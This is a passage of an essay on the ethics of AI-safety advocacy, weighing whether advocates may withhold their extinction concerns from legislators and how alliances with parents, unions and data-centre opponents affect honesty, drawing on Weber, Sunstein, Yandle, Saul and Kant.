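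Weber's example of conviction is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Showing him that his actions will strengthen his enemies and worsen the oppression of his class won't sway him at all. If things go badly, he blames the world or other people's stupidity. A responsible politician takes people's ordinary failings into account. An advocate guided only by conviction would tell the legislator her full view and, if he then voted against the bill, blame his cowardice. If she followed an ethic of responsibility and could have predicted the cowardice, she would accept some blame for the lost vote.

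Weber also discusses some Germans' belief that truthfulness required them to publish all official documents, especially those that blamed Germany. He replied that one-sided publication would obscure the truth by stirring up passions, and might do a nation harm that took decades to repair. He wanted non-partisans to investigate thoroughly, so his complaint was that the disclosures were incomplete. His argument therefore gives little support to an advocate who wants to tell a legislator less, although pragmatists could use it as a warning against blurting out true things.

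The ethic of responsibility doesn't always favour tact. The advocate could also have foreseen that the legislator would vote for yearly reports, decide that he had dealt with AI, and later oppose a halt because nobody had told him why one might be necessary. Weber says that no system of ethics can determine when a good end justifies a dangerous means. He was thinking mainly of violence, which he considered the decisive means of politics, so applying his point to campaign messages is an analogy.

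Weber thought the two ethics supplement each other, and that only someone who combines them has a calling for politics. He suspected that nine out of ten of the conviction politicians of his day were windbags, but he admired a mature person who feels responsible for consequences and still reaches a point where he says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He also thought people would never have achieved what was possible if they hadn't repeatedly reached for the impossible. A pragmatist who took this seriously would have limits. If a governor offered to sign the reporting bill in exchange for her testimony that the companies had the danger under control, the pragmatist would have to refuse, even if that meant losing the bill.

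### Nearer harms for a mass audience

People watching an advertisement give it less time than a legislator gives a meeting, and they can't ask questions. In 2026 a technology founder who was new to AI safety argued that messages for this audience shouldn't open with extinction, because people organise against harms that are close, specific and possible to fight, such as a higher electricity bill or a chatbot that befriends their child. The founder cited a British experiment in which extinction motivated people less than any other harm tested, and also compared two campaigns. PauseAI's biggest protest drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. In the same period, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was dropped. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition is easier than travelling to a protest.

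The founder argued more broadly that companies' money buys the most influence on technical questions that few people follow, because lobbyists face little competition there. Once voters care, a politician may lose more votes by repealing a safety rule than donations could win back. An organised public could therefore protect AI laws while experts work out what the laws should require. The founder proposed opening with different subjects for different audiences, but didn't want anyone to stop working on catastrophic risk, and praised ControlAI for persuading British parliamentarians directly.

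One reader replied that they thought extinction risk was massively overblown and would never join a movement concerned only with that, but would join one about the harms AI does now. The founder also hopes that parents worried about AI companions will learn why companies can't make these systems reliably safe, and then think about the wider consequences. This is a guess, and PauseAI's failure to recruit artists through their anger about copyright suggests that many people would not move beyond their first concern.

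### The "Protect What's Human" campaign

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, began a campaign of this kind in February 2026. Its announcement, Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, puts the budget at up to $8 million. The campaign started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each.

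Cody Combs's *Protect what's human* describes two of the advertisements, each a minute long. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and whether they will think for themselves. The narrator adds that machines cannot raise children. In the other, which is about work, the narrator says that "our hands built America" and that the same hands must build what comes next. Its closing text urges viewers to regulate AI. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, endorsed the campaign. None of the lines that Combs and Hardin quote from the advertisements mention extinction or superintelligence.

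The Future of Life Institute is much blunter elsewhere. In late 2025 it gathered hundreds of public figures behind a petition against superintelligence, and a headline in its *Media room* describes them as calling for "a Prohibition on Superintelligence". On another page, also headed *Protect what's human*, the institute includes extinction among the dangers that experts have warned about and writes, "We must stop the development of superhuman AI." It also lists the advertising campaign openly among its projects and describes the campaign's purpose as regulation "to keep AI safe and under our control".

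The institute announced the campaign under its own name, which distinguishes it from the parents' group in the fifth statement. The campaign also does not look like the insincere claim about jobs. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, says in the announcement that companies are designing AI to replace people. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told the news agency AFP that superintelligence could, by definition, replace every human job. For Aguirre and Tegmark, then, the advertisement about work concerns an early effect of the technology they most want to stop. The advertisement about children is less closely tied to that concern, because a chatbot can harm a lonely teenager without being anywhere near superintelligent.

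A viewer who looks up the institute finds something like the second statement, which gives the nearer reason first and makes the larger one available. A viewer who sees only the advertisement gets something closer to the third, although the sponsor isn't avoiding a question, since viewers can't ask one. The advertisements are least candid about the aim. Someone in Iowa who hears "regulate AI" may imagine age limits and safety tests, while the sponsor also wants to prohibit a whole class of AI. Aguirre says the campaign "isn't anti-tech", and he could fairly argue that a ban on superintelligence would leave most useful AI alone. But viewers can't consider that argument unless they know about the ban, which the advertisement could mention in one sentence at the end.

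### Who decides what is unsayable

Pragmatists rely on somebody's judgement about what lawmakers are willing to hear, and for years hardly anyone tested that judgement. Habryka recalled that for about five years people in AI governance were usually the loudest in urging others to talk less about extinction and stay out of the media, because they feared the whole field would look like clowns. He thought policy began to move only when people ignored this advice and published the pause letter and the statement on extinction, and that they could perhaps have done so at least a year earlier. OliviaJ doubted that anyone could have spoken so openly before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared. Habryka allowed that everything might have depended on ChatGPT, so the episode doesn't show that the cautious advice was wrong when people gave it.

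It does show why such advice can outlast its usefulness. Policy staff have the most to lose from trying a blunt message too early, because their own reputations are at stake, and they have little to gain from learning that it works. OliviaJ thought they probably wouldn't have spoken out at that time if nobody else had.

Someone who briefs ministerial advisers and senior civil servants in Europe thinks both camps pay too much attention to framing. This adviser estimates that about 2 percent of the policymakers they deal with have heard enough about the danger to form an opinion, and that another 10 percent or so have heard mainly dismissals of it. The remaining 88 percent, including people in important AI governance jobs, have never had a conversation about it. The adviser considers the choice of message a real but secondary question, because too few people are talking to officials.

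These figures are one person's impression of their own contacts. If they are even roughly right, most officials haven't rejected the argument about extinction, and claims that they won't listen to it are mostly predictions. Pragmatists could reply that when advocates are scarce, each meeting matters more, so a bad first impression is harder to repair. But if nobody else will tell an official about extinction, an advocate who leaves it out can't assume the official will hear about it later.

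Pragmatists must also consider the harm done if their secrecy is discovered. Habryka feared that officials who found a network of people hiding their connections would respond with something like McCarthyism, because they couldn't tell who belonged to the network or whether its members were still hiding. By the time of the dialogue, Politico had already published articles about effective altruists' influence in Washington. OliviaJ was glad it had, and thought the articles had so far done very little to block the work of the people they exposed. If so, some of the secrecy had been unnecessary even by the pragmatists' own standard.

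### Whether small laws grow

SB 1047 is an awkward case for the stepping-stone argument. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* asks what advocates gain from moderation if even that bill met fierce opposition and failed. Part of the problem may be that companies, like advocates, expect a reporting law to lead to stricter ones, which gives them a reason to fight it almost as hard as they would fight the stricter laws.

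Pragmatists can point out that California enacted a milder law on advanced AI a year after the veto. New York followed, and in 2026 Illinois added a requirement for yearly independent audits. The rules grew stronger as one state built on another's law, but none of these laws stops a company from training a more powerful system. California's voters also expanded the state's privacy law two years after it passed, and some twenty states copied it. In the European Union, however, lawmakers postponed and trimmed important parts of the AI Act before they took effect. A partial law seems most likely to grow if people still care about the subject after it passes, which supports the founder's plan for an organised public.

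People might still care about something that doesn't serve the advocate's purposes. A law written to protect children from chatbots would deal with products that people use, perhaps through age checks or limits on what a chatbot may say. Superintelligence could become dangerous before it had any customers, while a company was still training it or using it internally. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht expects many worries about present-day AI to turn into disputes over product design and everyday use, although he thinks these disputes will still affect the chances for laws on the most advanced systems. The founder answers that both kinds of law need testing, incident reports and independent oversight. But inspectors who know how to check whether a chatbot flatters teenagers wouldn't necessarily know how to check whether a system was deceiving its developers.

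Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, said in TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025) that his bill was about catastrophic harms, such as biological threats and attacks on critical infrastructure, and that separate bills dealt with bias and discrimination. A modest bill can therefore be open about the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. Bores's examples don't include a system escaping human control, but rules written for catastrophes are easier to extend to that danger than rules written for companion chatbots.

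A movement can also end up wanting something different from what its founders want. Weber warned that a leader who depends on followers can't control what he finally achieves, because it depends on their motives. Suppose a campaign recruits a million people who want to protect their jobs, and the AI companies offer a generous guarantee of employment in return for being left to build superintelligence. Most of the members might happily accept, and the organisers would then have to tell them that the campaign had a different aim.

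## The case for alliances among people with different reasons

Supporters of alliances would let the people who care most about jobs speak for themselves. When a safety advocate and a union organiser visit a legislator together, the organiser says that the AI companies want to replace his members, and the advocate says that the companies may get everyone killed. Both ask for the same vote, and the legislator can judge each person's real reasons.

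An alliance between an organiser who wants to protect workers and a campaigner who worries about AI systems that resist control needs a rule that serves both aims. A law that stops AI companies from sacking employees who report dangers would do so, because it protects workers, and those employees may be the first to notice such a system. Yearly safety reports are a worse choice, because the campaigner would have to go along with the organiser's misleading claim that they protected jobs.

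### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argued that in well-functioning legal systems, people who disagree about fundamental principles often agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it. They use no more abstract a theory than the case requires, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two judges might agree that a landlord must return a tenant's deposit, although one thinks the law exists to enforce promises and the other, to protect the weak. Sunstein considered such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people who differ to show each other respect.

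In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), the AI policy researchers Stix and Maas applied the idea to the split between people concerned with AI's present harms and people concerned with more advanced systems. They recommended it when a disagreement looks impossible to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent. They feared that if the field kept quarrelling in public, policymakers would start to treat it as a collection of interest groups.

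Stix and Maas suggest four subjects on which the two sides could work together: norms for publishing research that people might misuse, military AI, AI-enabled disinformation, and technologies that let the powerful shape what citizens see and value. On the last of these, two people could vote for the same transparency rule for different reasons. One may want restrictions because of what companies already do with personal data, while the other may fear that a future generation will use far better tools to impose its values on everyone who comes after.

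The allies leave their different reasons out of the rule, but they don't have to hide them from each other or from the legislator. An advocate therefore can't cite Sunstein to justify keeping quiet about extinction when someone asks why she is involved.

Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. Because the parties never work out where their agreement ends, a new development in AI may split them without warning. If they hurry to pass one policy, they may skip the conversation that would have led both to prefer a different one. Worst of all, they may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which hides their disagreement without producing a policy. Stix and Maas advise allies to base their agreement on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

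Their evidence that united fields get more done comes from only three earlier technologies. They were also thinking mainly of scholars, who have little to gain financially from a rule, whereas an advocate looking for votes will meet people with a lot of money at stake.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle took a government job reviewing proposed regulations and expected to teach the regulators some economics. Many of them already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle 1983) explains this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The regulators were also content, since the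 laws were easy to administer.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, published 16 years later, describes the mechanism more fully. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act. The bootleggers stay out of sight and spend some of their expected profits on getting the law passed. Yandle thinks neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough by themselves. The bootleggers can even rely on the Baptists to watch for violations.

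Yandle advises looking at a rule's details, because bootleggers care more about those than about the principle. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. In his example from the 1990s, the American government closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl's habitat, and the price of lumber rose sharply. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land but could sell the rest of its wood for more. It earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81 percent more than a year earlier.

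The union organiser can tell the legislator exactly why he wants the law, but a bootlegger can hardly admit that it would help him sell more illegal whiskey. An advocate can use this difference as a rough test of a prospective ally. If the ally couldn't state his own reason in front of the legislator, he is probably relying on the advocate's reason to win the vote.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) used Yandle's idea to argue against AI regulation in an essay with a section headed "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he considered the fear of AI a moral panic, and called the people who spread it Baptists and the people who took advantage of it bootleggers. McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, repeated the charge on behalf of Andreessen's firm, a16z. He says the idealists think they are protecting the public, while the opportunists know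 they are protecting their market share. He argues that large companies have lawyers and compliance staff, so a rule that only inconveniences them can put a start-up out of business. He also claims that advocacy groups take money from established corporations that would benefit, but he doesn't name one.

The charge is worth checking against particular bills. If a law required every developer to buy an expensive licence, the richest companies might quietly welcome it. If it applied only to the few companies that train the most powerful systems, those companies would gain much less. McCune says some versions of SB 1047 would have affected research labs and hobbyists as well as the largest companies, which is the right sort of complaint because reading the bill can settle it. But a law can enrich a company and still prevent a disaster, so finding a bootlegger doesn't show that the Baptists are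 wrong. Opponents of regulation can have bootleggers too. A firm that invests in start-ups profits when they escape costly rules, and McCune's public reason, the freedom of small builders to compete, is as respectable as any Baptist's.

### Parents, conservatives, unions and artists

In the summer of 2025 a broad alliance fought a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht writes that in 2016 its members could have been at the Democratic convention or on the editorial board of Breitbart News, the right-wing site. They didn't need to agree about AI to oppose the moratorium. A parents' group could oppose it to defend its state's chatbot law, and a safety group to defend its state's law on catastrophic risk.

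Some of these groups then formed a more permanent alliance. Fox News reports that the Alliance for a Better Future launched with a video of parents telling Congress how chatbots had harmed their children and driven some of them toward suicide. Its policy council includes the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the Family Policy Alliance, a Christian lobbying group. It expected to spend at least eight figures in its first year. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, wants lawmakers to consider workers and creators as well as children, and believes companies can make great AI "with American values, not just Silicon Valley values".

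Someone who fears extinction could honestly join Kelly in asking for independent tests before companies release a product. Their alliance might end soon afterwards, since Kelly could reasonably claim victory once chatbots were safe for children.

Unions bring voters, which AI safety groups don't have. In an earlier essay, Leicht points out that politicians listen to groups whose supporters can decide elections in important states, and that software engineers are few and live mostly in San Francisco. He expects politicians who campaign on jobs to favour rules that make AI harder for businesses to adopt, and he thinks such rules would eventually hurt workers. An advocate who wants to slow AI down may not mind these rules, but Leicht also warns that populist rules could push the riskiest development further into secrecy.

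Artists mostly want companies to ask permission and pay before training on their work. A large enough fee would make training more expensive, which a safety advocate might welcome. The biggest companies could probably afford it, though, and might prefer a fee that their smaller rivals couldn't pay. Once the artists were paid, they might well leave the alliance.

Joining an alliance requires less of people than the recruitment PauseAI tried with artists, because members don't have to adopt one another's fears. One left-wing writer on AI safety wanted a movement that engaged everyone, but did not want to pretend to be conservative or make conservatives pretend to be leftists. The writer preferred groups to support one another without merging or adopting the same arguments. This lets each group argue candidly, but nobody can tell the parents or the artists to turn down a settlement.

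### Data centres

Companies train advanced AI on enormous numbers of chips in data centres. A resident who stops a data centre and an advocate who wants less computing power for AI therefore seem to want the same thing. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that AI safety advocates should run "full speed ahead" towards people who worry about data centres. He was describing how to reach an imaginary family in Ohio with a father uneasy about AI at work, a teenager who uses ChatGPT, and a data centre going up behind the neighbourhood school.

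The advocate can join the residents without hiding anything. She can tell the planning meeting that she lives nearby, cares somewhat about the noise, and mainly objects to what the company will do with the chips. It is less clear how much she would gain. If one town refuses, the company may build in the next county after a delay of a few months at most. Leicht notes that American companies also have projects in the Emirates. An American inspector would have less authority there. Local refusals would limit AI development only if they became so common that companies couldn't find enough sites anywhere.

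The residents also have good reasons to settle. Suppose the company offers to pay for its own power lines, cool its machines with recycled water and put up a wall against the noise. These offers sensibly address the residents' complaints, and a town that needs tax revenue might gladly accept them. They don't address the advocate's complaint, because the data centre would still train AI just as well.

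A national moratorium on new data centres would be harder to escape. Transformer, describing Leicht's worries about a popular movement, mentions such moratoriums as demands that can rally a crowd but may not be great policy. The story of the spotted owl suggests one reason they may not be. A ban on new data centres would leave the old ones running, and computing power would become scarcer and more valuable. The companies that already owned the most computing power might pull further ahead of their rivals, and these would often be the companies the advocate most wants to stop. She might still support the ban if it held them back as well, but she should expect some of them to profit from it.

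Suppose an ally in the campaign writes a leaflet claiming that the data centre will drain the river and double everyone's electricity bill. The advocate has read the permit application and thinks the centre would use about as much water as a golf course and raise bills by a few percent. If she hands out the leaflet, she is being as insincere as if she had made the claim about jobs to the legislator, even though she didn't write it.

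She should first check whether the claim really is exaggerated. An amount of water that hardly matters beside a large river could matter a great deal in a town whose wells are running low. Whether households pay for new power lines depends on how the regulator divides the cost. She therefore can't dismiss a local fear by citing a national average, or prove a national crisis from one dry town. She could ask the utility for its figures and make the strongest claim they support. That claim may be strong enough. Leicht, who wants AI to spread quickly, expects local lawmakers to oppose data centres over the cost of living once the effect on electricity prices becomes visible.

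Advocates also have a practical reason to be careful. An engineer can check a claim about water in an afternoon, but nobody can check a claim about extinction that way. A listener who catches an advocate using a bad number about a river has some reason to doubt her about superintelligence. Such errors are an easy way to lose expert credibility, which Leicht told Transformer is one of the AI safety community's greatest assets.

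What she owes the audience is less clear when an ally makes the exaggerated claim while she is sitting next to him. Alliances would not last if allies corrected each other's every sentence in public. She can refuse to repeat the claim, show him the figures in private, and answer honestly if anyone asks her. He may be grateful, since the company will probably send an engineer to the next hearing who could refute the claim. If he keeps using the number and introduces her as the campaign's AI expert, her silence starts to look like an endorsement, and she should either correct him or stop appearing with him.

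### Alliances held together by a word

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses the term "conflationary alliance" for a group held together by a word that its members understand differently. "AI safety" could easily be such a word. A mother may mean that a chatbot shouldn't encourage her son to hurt himself, a union organiser may mean that a machine shouldn't take his members' jobs, and Soares may mean that nobody should build superintelligence. All three could march behind a "Make AI safe" banner, but they would discover that they wanted different things when somebody had to write the bill.

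The marchers agree on a slogan but disagree about the law, which is almost the reverse of what Sunstein described, where judges agree on a ruling for different reasons.

The marchers might answer that their concerns are connected. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are "symptoms". He thinks the disease is a set of unaccountable billionaires trying to concentrate enormous power in their companies, and that the people who warn of extinction have been fighting it from another angle. This would give everyone a common enemy, and it is partly true, since the companies do resist many kinds of rules. But a misaligned superintelligence would be just as dangerous if a perfectly accountable public agency built it, and someone who accepted McCoy's diagnosis could conclude that the government should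 take over the companies and continue their work.

A participant in an online discussion of "big-tent" protests made a more basic objection. The participant would be happier with a broad coalition if there were already a policy that would greatly reduce the danger and only needed more votes. But they argued that the policies that would help are radical, such as an international pause or a ban on private individuals owning more than eight of the chips used for AI. In their view, politicians will consider such policies only if they understand what the companies are trying to build, and talk about present-day harms tends to distract them from that.

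By this argument, how useful an alliance is depends on how much it asks for. A legislator can vote for whistleblower protection because the union supports it, without ever thinking about superintelligence, and the law will work just as well. Such borrowed reasons can't win his support for an international halt, because he would have to defend it against the companies, the military and his own party, and "my constituents dislike data centres" would not be a strong enough defence. An advocate who wants a halt might therefore join alliances for small laws, but she would still have to explain her main reason herself.

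### The Great American AI Act

In 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented the Great American AI Act, a draft law of nearly 300 pages that tested the alliance against the moratorium. As Leicht describes it, the draft would have adopted a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. In return, the industry would have got preemption, meaning that the federal law would displace many state laws on AI development.

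Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. Leicht reports that they called preemption a nonstarter and saw the draft as evidence that the industry had captured Congress. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. According to Leicht, they didn't mention what the draft would do for safety.

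Leicht liked the draft, and the groups might explain their decision differently, but the reasoning he attributes to them is sensible. They think the industry should have to offer more for preemption as states pass more laws and voters pay more attention to AI, so it would be foolish to accept a deal now. They can also point out that California, New York and Illinois built on one another's laws. If Congress displaces those laws and then fails to update its own, the states can't fill the gap.

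The argument for waiting is weaker for people who expect superintelligence soon, because a better bargain in 2029 is worth little to someone who thinks the decisive systems will arrive in 2028. The argument also depends on the industry's position getting worse. In his earlier essay, Leicht argued that the technology investors and officials around the Trump administration were losing influence as AI became a subject for ordinary voters, which seems a good reason not to settle with them yet. He drew the opposite conclusion because he expected populists to replace them. Some populists had included safety proposals in their bills, but he thought these commitments were incidental and might not survive once such politicians had to govern.

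According to Leicht, the safety groups also refused the deal because of their alliance. Most of its members, such as the unions and the child safety groups, would never accept a deal that gave the industry preemption in return for rules on the most advanced systems. The alliance was very good at stopping a bad law, but its members had never agreed on what a good one would contain. By taking the deal, the safety groups would have got much of what they wanted but given up laws that their allies cared about. Leicht considers having to refuse such a deal a drawback of the strategy, while an ally would consider the refusal keeping one's word. A movement that abandoned the parents in 2026 would also find few partners for its next campaign.

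The advertisements are harder to defend. Americans for Responsible Innovation may sincerely believe that state laws protect children, in which case it can say so. But if it mainly hoped for a better federal bargain on advanced AI, it was presenting its allies' reason as its own. Viewers in Trahan's district also couldn't have learned from the advertisements, as Leicht describes them, that she had proposed stricter rules for the most dangerous systems. The alliance could have let a parents' group make the case about children and had the safety group explain, under its own name, why the safety provisions weren't worth what had to be given up for them.

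Leicht admits that the draft was almost certainly never going to pass. He worries more about the next politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the alliance about copyright, privacy or the economy. That politician may have learned that a new idea earns "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it". Nobody knows yet how many politicians were put off.

### Whether experts can win without allies

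McCoy thinks the AI safety community needs allies. He told Transformer that Congress will pass some sort of AI law and that the constituencies that organise will decide what is in it. A persuasive argument about extinction will never outweigh the industry's money and influence unless the people making it ally with others who have power of their own. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. The March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office drew a couple of hundred people at most.

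In the same article, Leicht objects that a movement for everyone's concerns will drop extinction. He calls this becoming an "omnicause". Transformer replies that extinction already comes last among the public's worries about AI in one poll, so it may need other causes to get into a law at all. This answers half of the objection. Allies may help an advocate get a role in drafting the bill, but they won't necessarily defend her clause when negotiators start cutting provisions.

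Broad movements also need spokespeople, and experts can't always control them. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, hired Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the companies' labs and burn them down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the companies down. He still thinks the movement should take "side roads" to its destination, because people who refuse to take them get stuck.

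Even Leicht doesn't want the experts to work alone. In his essay on the coming flood of money, he proposes many separate safety organisations, each able to talk to a different part of American politics. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so conservatives who worry about China and progressives who distrust corporations must both be able to justify it to their own voters. They could keep fighting about jobs and copyright elsewhere. This is close to Sunstein's idea, except that the agreement is among the lawmakers, and no single alliance has to hold all their supporters together.

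Leicht reports, and takes seriously, a reply from the groups that rejected the draft. They expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and argue that no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups, the industry and public opinion all at once. If they are right, a safety organisation that can talk to everyone but brings no voters won't get its bill passed. The defeat of the moratorium doesn't settle whether they are right, because the allies only had to oppose it and never had to choose between their own laws and a federal one.

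The allies might have avoided some of the trouble over the draft by asking one another earlier what offer would make them leave the alliance. The artists might have named a licence fee, and the parents a strong law on chatbots. The safety groups would then have had to say whether they would accept preemption in return for strict rules on advanced AI, and the parents could have decided whether to rely on the safety groups.

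## Whether leaving out one's main reason is deceit

An advocate might win the vote with a tactful meeting, alongside allies who all argue sincerely, and still have wronged the legislator by keeping her main reason to herself. Leahy and Gabe would say that she lied to him. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false is lying.
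2. Some advocates hide their belief that AI progress should stop, and people predictably conclude that these advocates are content for it to continue.
3. Therefore these advocates are lying.

Greenblatt disputes the claim about what advocates believe, replying that many of the accused don't think progress should stop. But the definition of lying is doubtful too. By this definition, a teacher who never mentions her religion at school lies to her pupils every day, because her silence will predictably lead some of them to think she has none. One of Christiano's colleagues thought most people wouldn't call such concealment lying, and complained that the word made it sound worse.

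Later in their post, Leahy and Gabe give a better definition. They say that you are lying if you state things mainly to get people to think you believe something else. By this definition, the teacher isn't lying, because the teacher isn't trying to mislead anyone. The advocate is lying if she talks about biological weapons so that the legislator will take her for a biosecurity specialist, but not if she chooses that topic because she has only twenty minutes.

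### Lying, misleading and withholding

In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) roughly distinguishes lying from deliberately misleading. A liar knowingly says something false, intending to deceive. In Saul's example, a speaker falsely claims to be an expert on statistics. Someone who deliberately misleads says something true, intending to lead her audience to a false belief. Saul's example is a speaker who mentions that she has appeared on a United Nations statistics panel. Someone who withholds information just doesn't bring the subject up, and may not want anyone to believe something false.

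The advocate's claim that the bill will protect jobs is a lie. She isn't lying when she talks only about biological weapons, because she believes what she says. But she is misleading the legislator if she wants him to think that weapons worry her most. If she doesn't care whether he thinks so, she is only withholding her main reason. Once he asks what else worries her and she changes the subject, it is hard to believe that she doesn't care.

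Saul's 2012 book argues that misleading is generally no less bad than lying, though many people feel that it is. One of her examples, repeated in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, is President Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." This may have been true in the present tense, but it encouraged people to believe that there had never been one. In Webber's (2023) summary of Saul's argument, lying and misleading need not differ in intention or outcome, or even much in the means used. Saul thinks we judge misleading more kindly because our opinion of the speaker's character affects our judgement of what the speaker did.

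One defence of misleading, on Jonathan Adler's reading of Kant, is that a speaker is responsible for what she says and a rational listener is responsible for what he infers from it. Saul replies that a mugger is no less guilty if his victim was carelessly walking through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. The reviewer isn't quite convinced, because a mugger doesn't need his victim to do anything, whereas a misled listener has to form the false belief himself. This defence has some force if the legislator could easily have looked up what the advocate's organisation wants, but very little if he tried to find out by asking her.

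Eli Tyre, who agreed with almost everything in Leahy and Gabe's post except its framing, also thought a direct question made a difference. He had spoken to people in AI policy while helping to evaluate a grant, and he thought many of them left out their more extreme beliefs. If someone asked them point-blank about an AI takeover and their answer implied a lower risk than they privately believed in, he didn't object to calling that a lie. He guessed that many would answer that way, though he had no specific evidence.

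It isn't always clear whether someone has dodged a question. When a senator asked Jason Matheny about apocalyptic risks, he answered "I don't know", and commenters disagreed about that answer. One thought the senator had mainly asked how soon the danger might come, which would make the answer fair. Another pointed out that two other witnesses had just played down such risks, so Matheny could have said that he disagreed. This commenter called his answer hiding rather than lying. Someone else drafted a better reply, saying that forecasting is very difficult but the concerns about catastrophe are credible. That would have taken less than a minute to say, so lack of time is a poor excuse for omitting it.

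### What the legislator is owed

Nobody has to disclose everything that influences them. A woman selling her house needn't tell buyers about her divorce, which only explains why she is selling, but she should mention a rotten beam in the attic, because it affects what they get. An advocate's fear of extinction is a bit like both. It explains why she came to the meeting, which may be her own business, but if she is right, it also concerns a danger more important than anything else the legislator will hear about that year.

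A legislator has a stronger claim to hear an advocate's main reason if he is relying on her for a full account of the danger. Legislators expect lobbyists to select their arguments, so a lobbyist who leaves one out may not mislead them much. An advocate who introduces herself as an independent expert doesn't have this excuse, and a witness who has sworn to tell the whole truth has even less justification for leaving something out. One commenter distinguished silence from lying but suggested that people may also have a duty to speak out when a matter is unusually important.

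The omission can also affect what the legislator thinks he is agreeing to. Suppose he offers to exempt any company whose models lack biological knowledge. Someone worried only about biological weapons might accept. The advocate objects because a system could escape human control without such knowledge, but she can't tell him that. Or suppose he promises his vote if she will treat yearly reports as a final settlement. If she accepts while planning to seek an international halt later, she has deceived him about the bargain, even if everything she said about weapons was true.

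### Announcing the tactic

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. One sign of this is that announcing the principle would make the plan fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), a principle that passes this test may still be unjust for another reason.

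Kant had in mind an ideal, rational public. In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok brings the test closer to ordinary life by asking whether the deceiver could justify the lie to reasonable people, including those in the position of the intended target. An advocate who gives her full view passes both tests. So does one who talks about weapons and offers to explain her larger worry, because she discloses the tactic by making the offer. But she couldn't tell the legislator, "I'm going to say this protects jobs because you'd like it to," and expect the claim to work. The letter from the parents' group would fail in the same way if it named the person running the group and the donor paying for it.

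When she talks about weapons and avoids his question, whether she passes Kant's test depends on how she describes her principle. "I talk about weapons so that legislators won't find out I want a halt" would defeat its own purpose if she announced it, but "Advocates choose which of their true reasons to present" would not, because it would surprise nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as a general problem with the test. Police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but they can announce that they sometimes carry out surprise raids. Stated generally enough, even "let people think you are pursuing one legitimate goal when you are really pursuing another" might pass, and that principle fairly describes the use of a proxy issue.

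The philosopher David Luban suggests a repair. If publicity would ruin a plan, this counts against the plan only if people would obstruct it at least partly for morally good reasons. Gangsters who hide from a raid have no such reasons, but the legislator might. If he would stop listening merely because extinction sounds weird, his reaction is weak evidence about whether the advocate is treating him fairly. If he would object because he doesn't want to help shut down an industry, his reason is respectable, and she is preventing him from acting on it. She may not know which reaction to expect.

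The advocate could also be open about withholding something. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. According to the encyclopedia, this is compatible with publicity if the permitted grounds for refusing are open to public discussion and there are procedural checks. She could similarly say, "I have other worries about AI, but I'd rather stick to this one today." The legislator might find this irritating, but he would know there was something to ask about, and she wouldn't have misled him.

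### Reasons a speaker thinks are sufficient

John Rawls's idea of "public reason" is that citizens should justify their positions on fundamental political questions with reasons that others could reasonably accept. Critics worry that this encourages people to invent respectable reasons they don't believe. The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman responded in "The Sincerity of Public Reason" (2011). According to the abstract in *Two papers on Public Reason* (2010), he defends a requirement that people give sincere justifications in public. He rejects both a stricter principle that would also apply to their motives and a looser one that would require only private sincerity.

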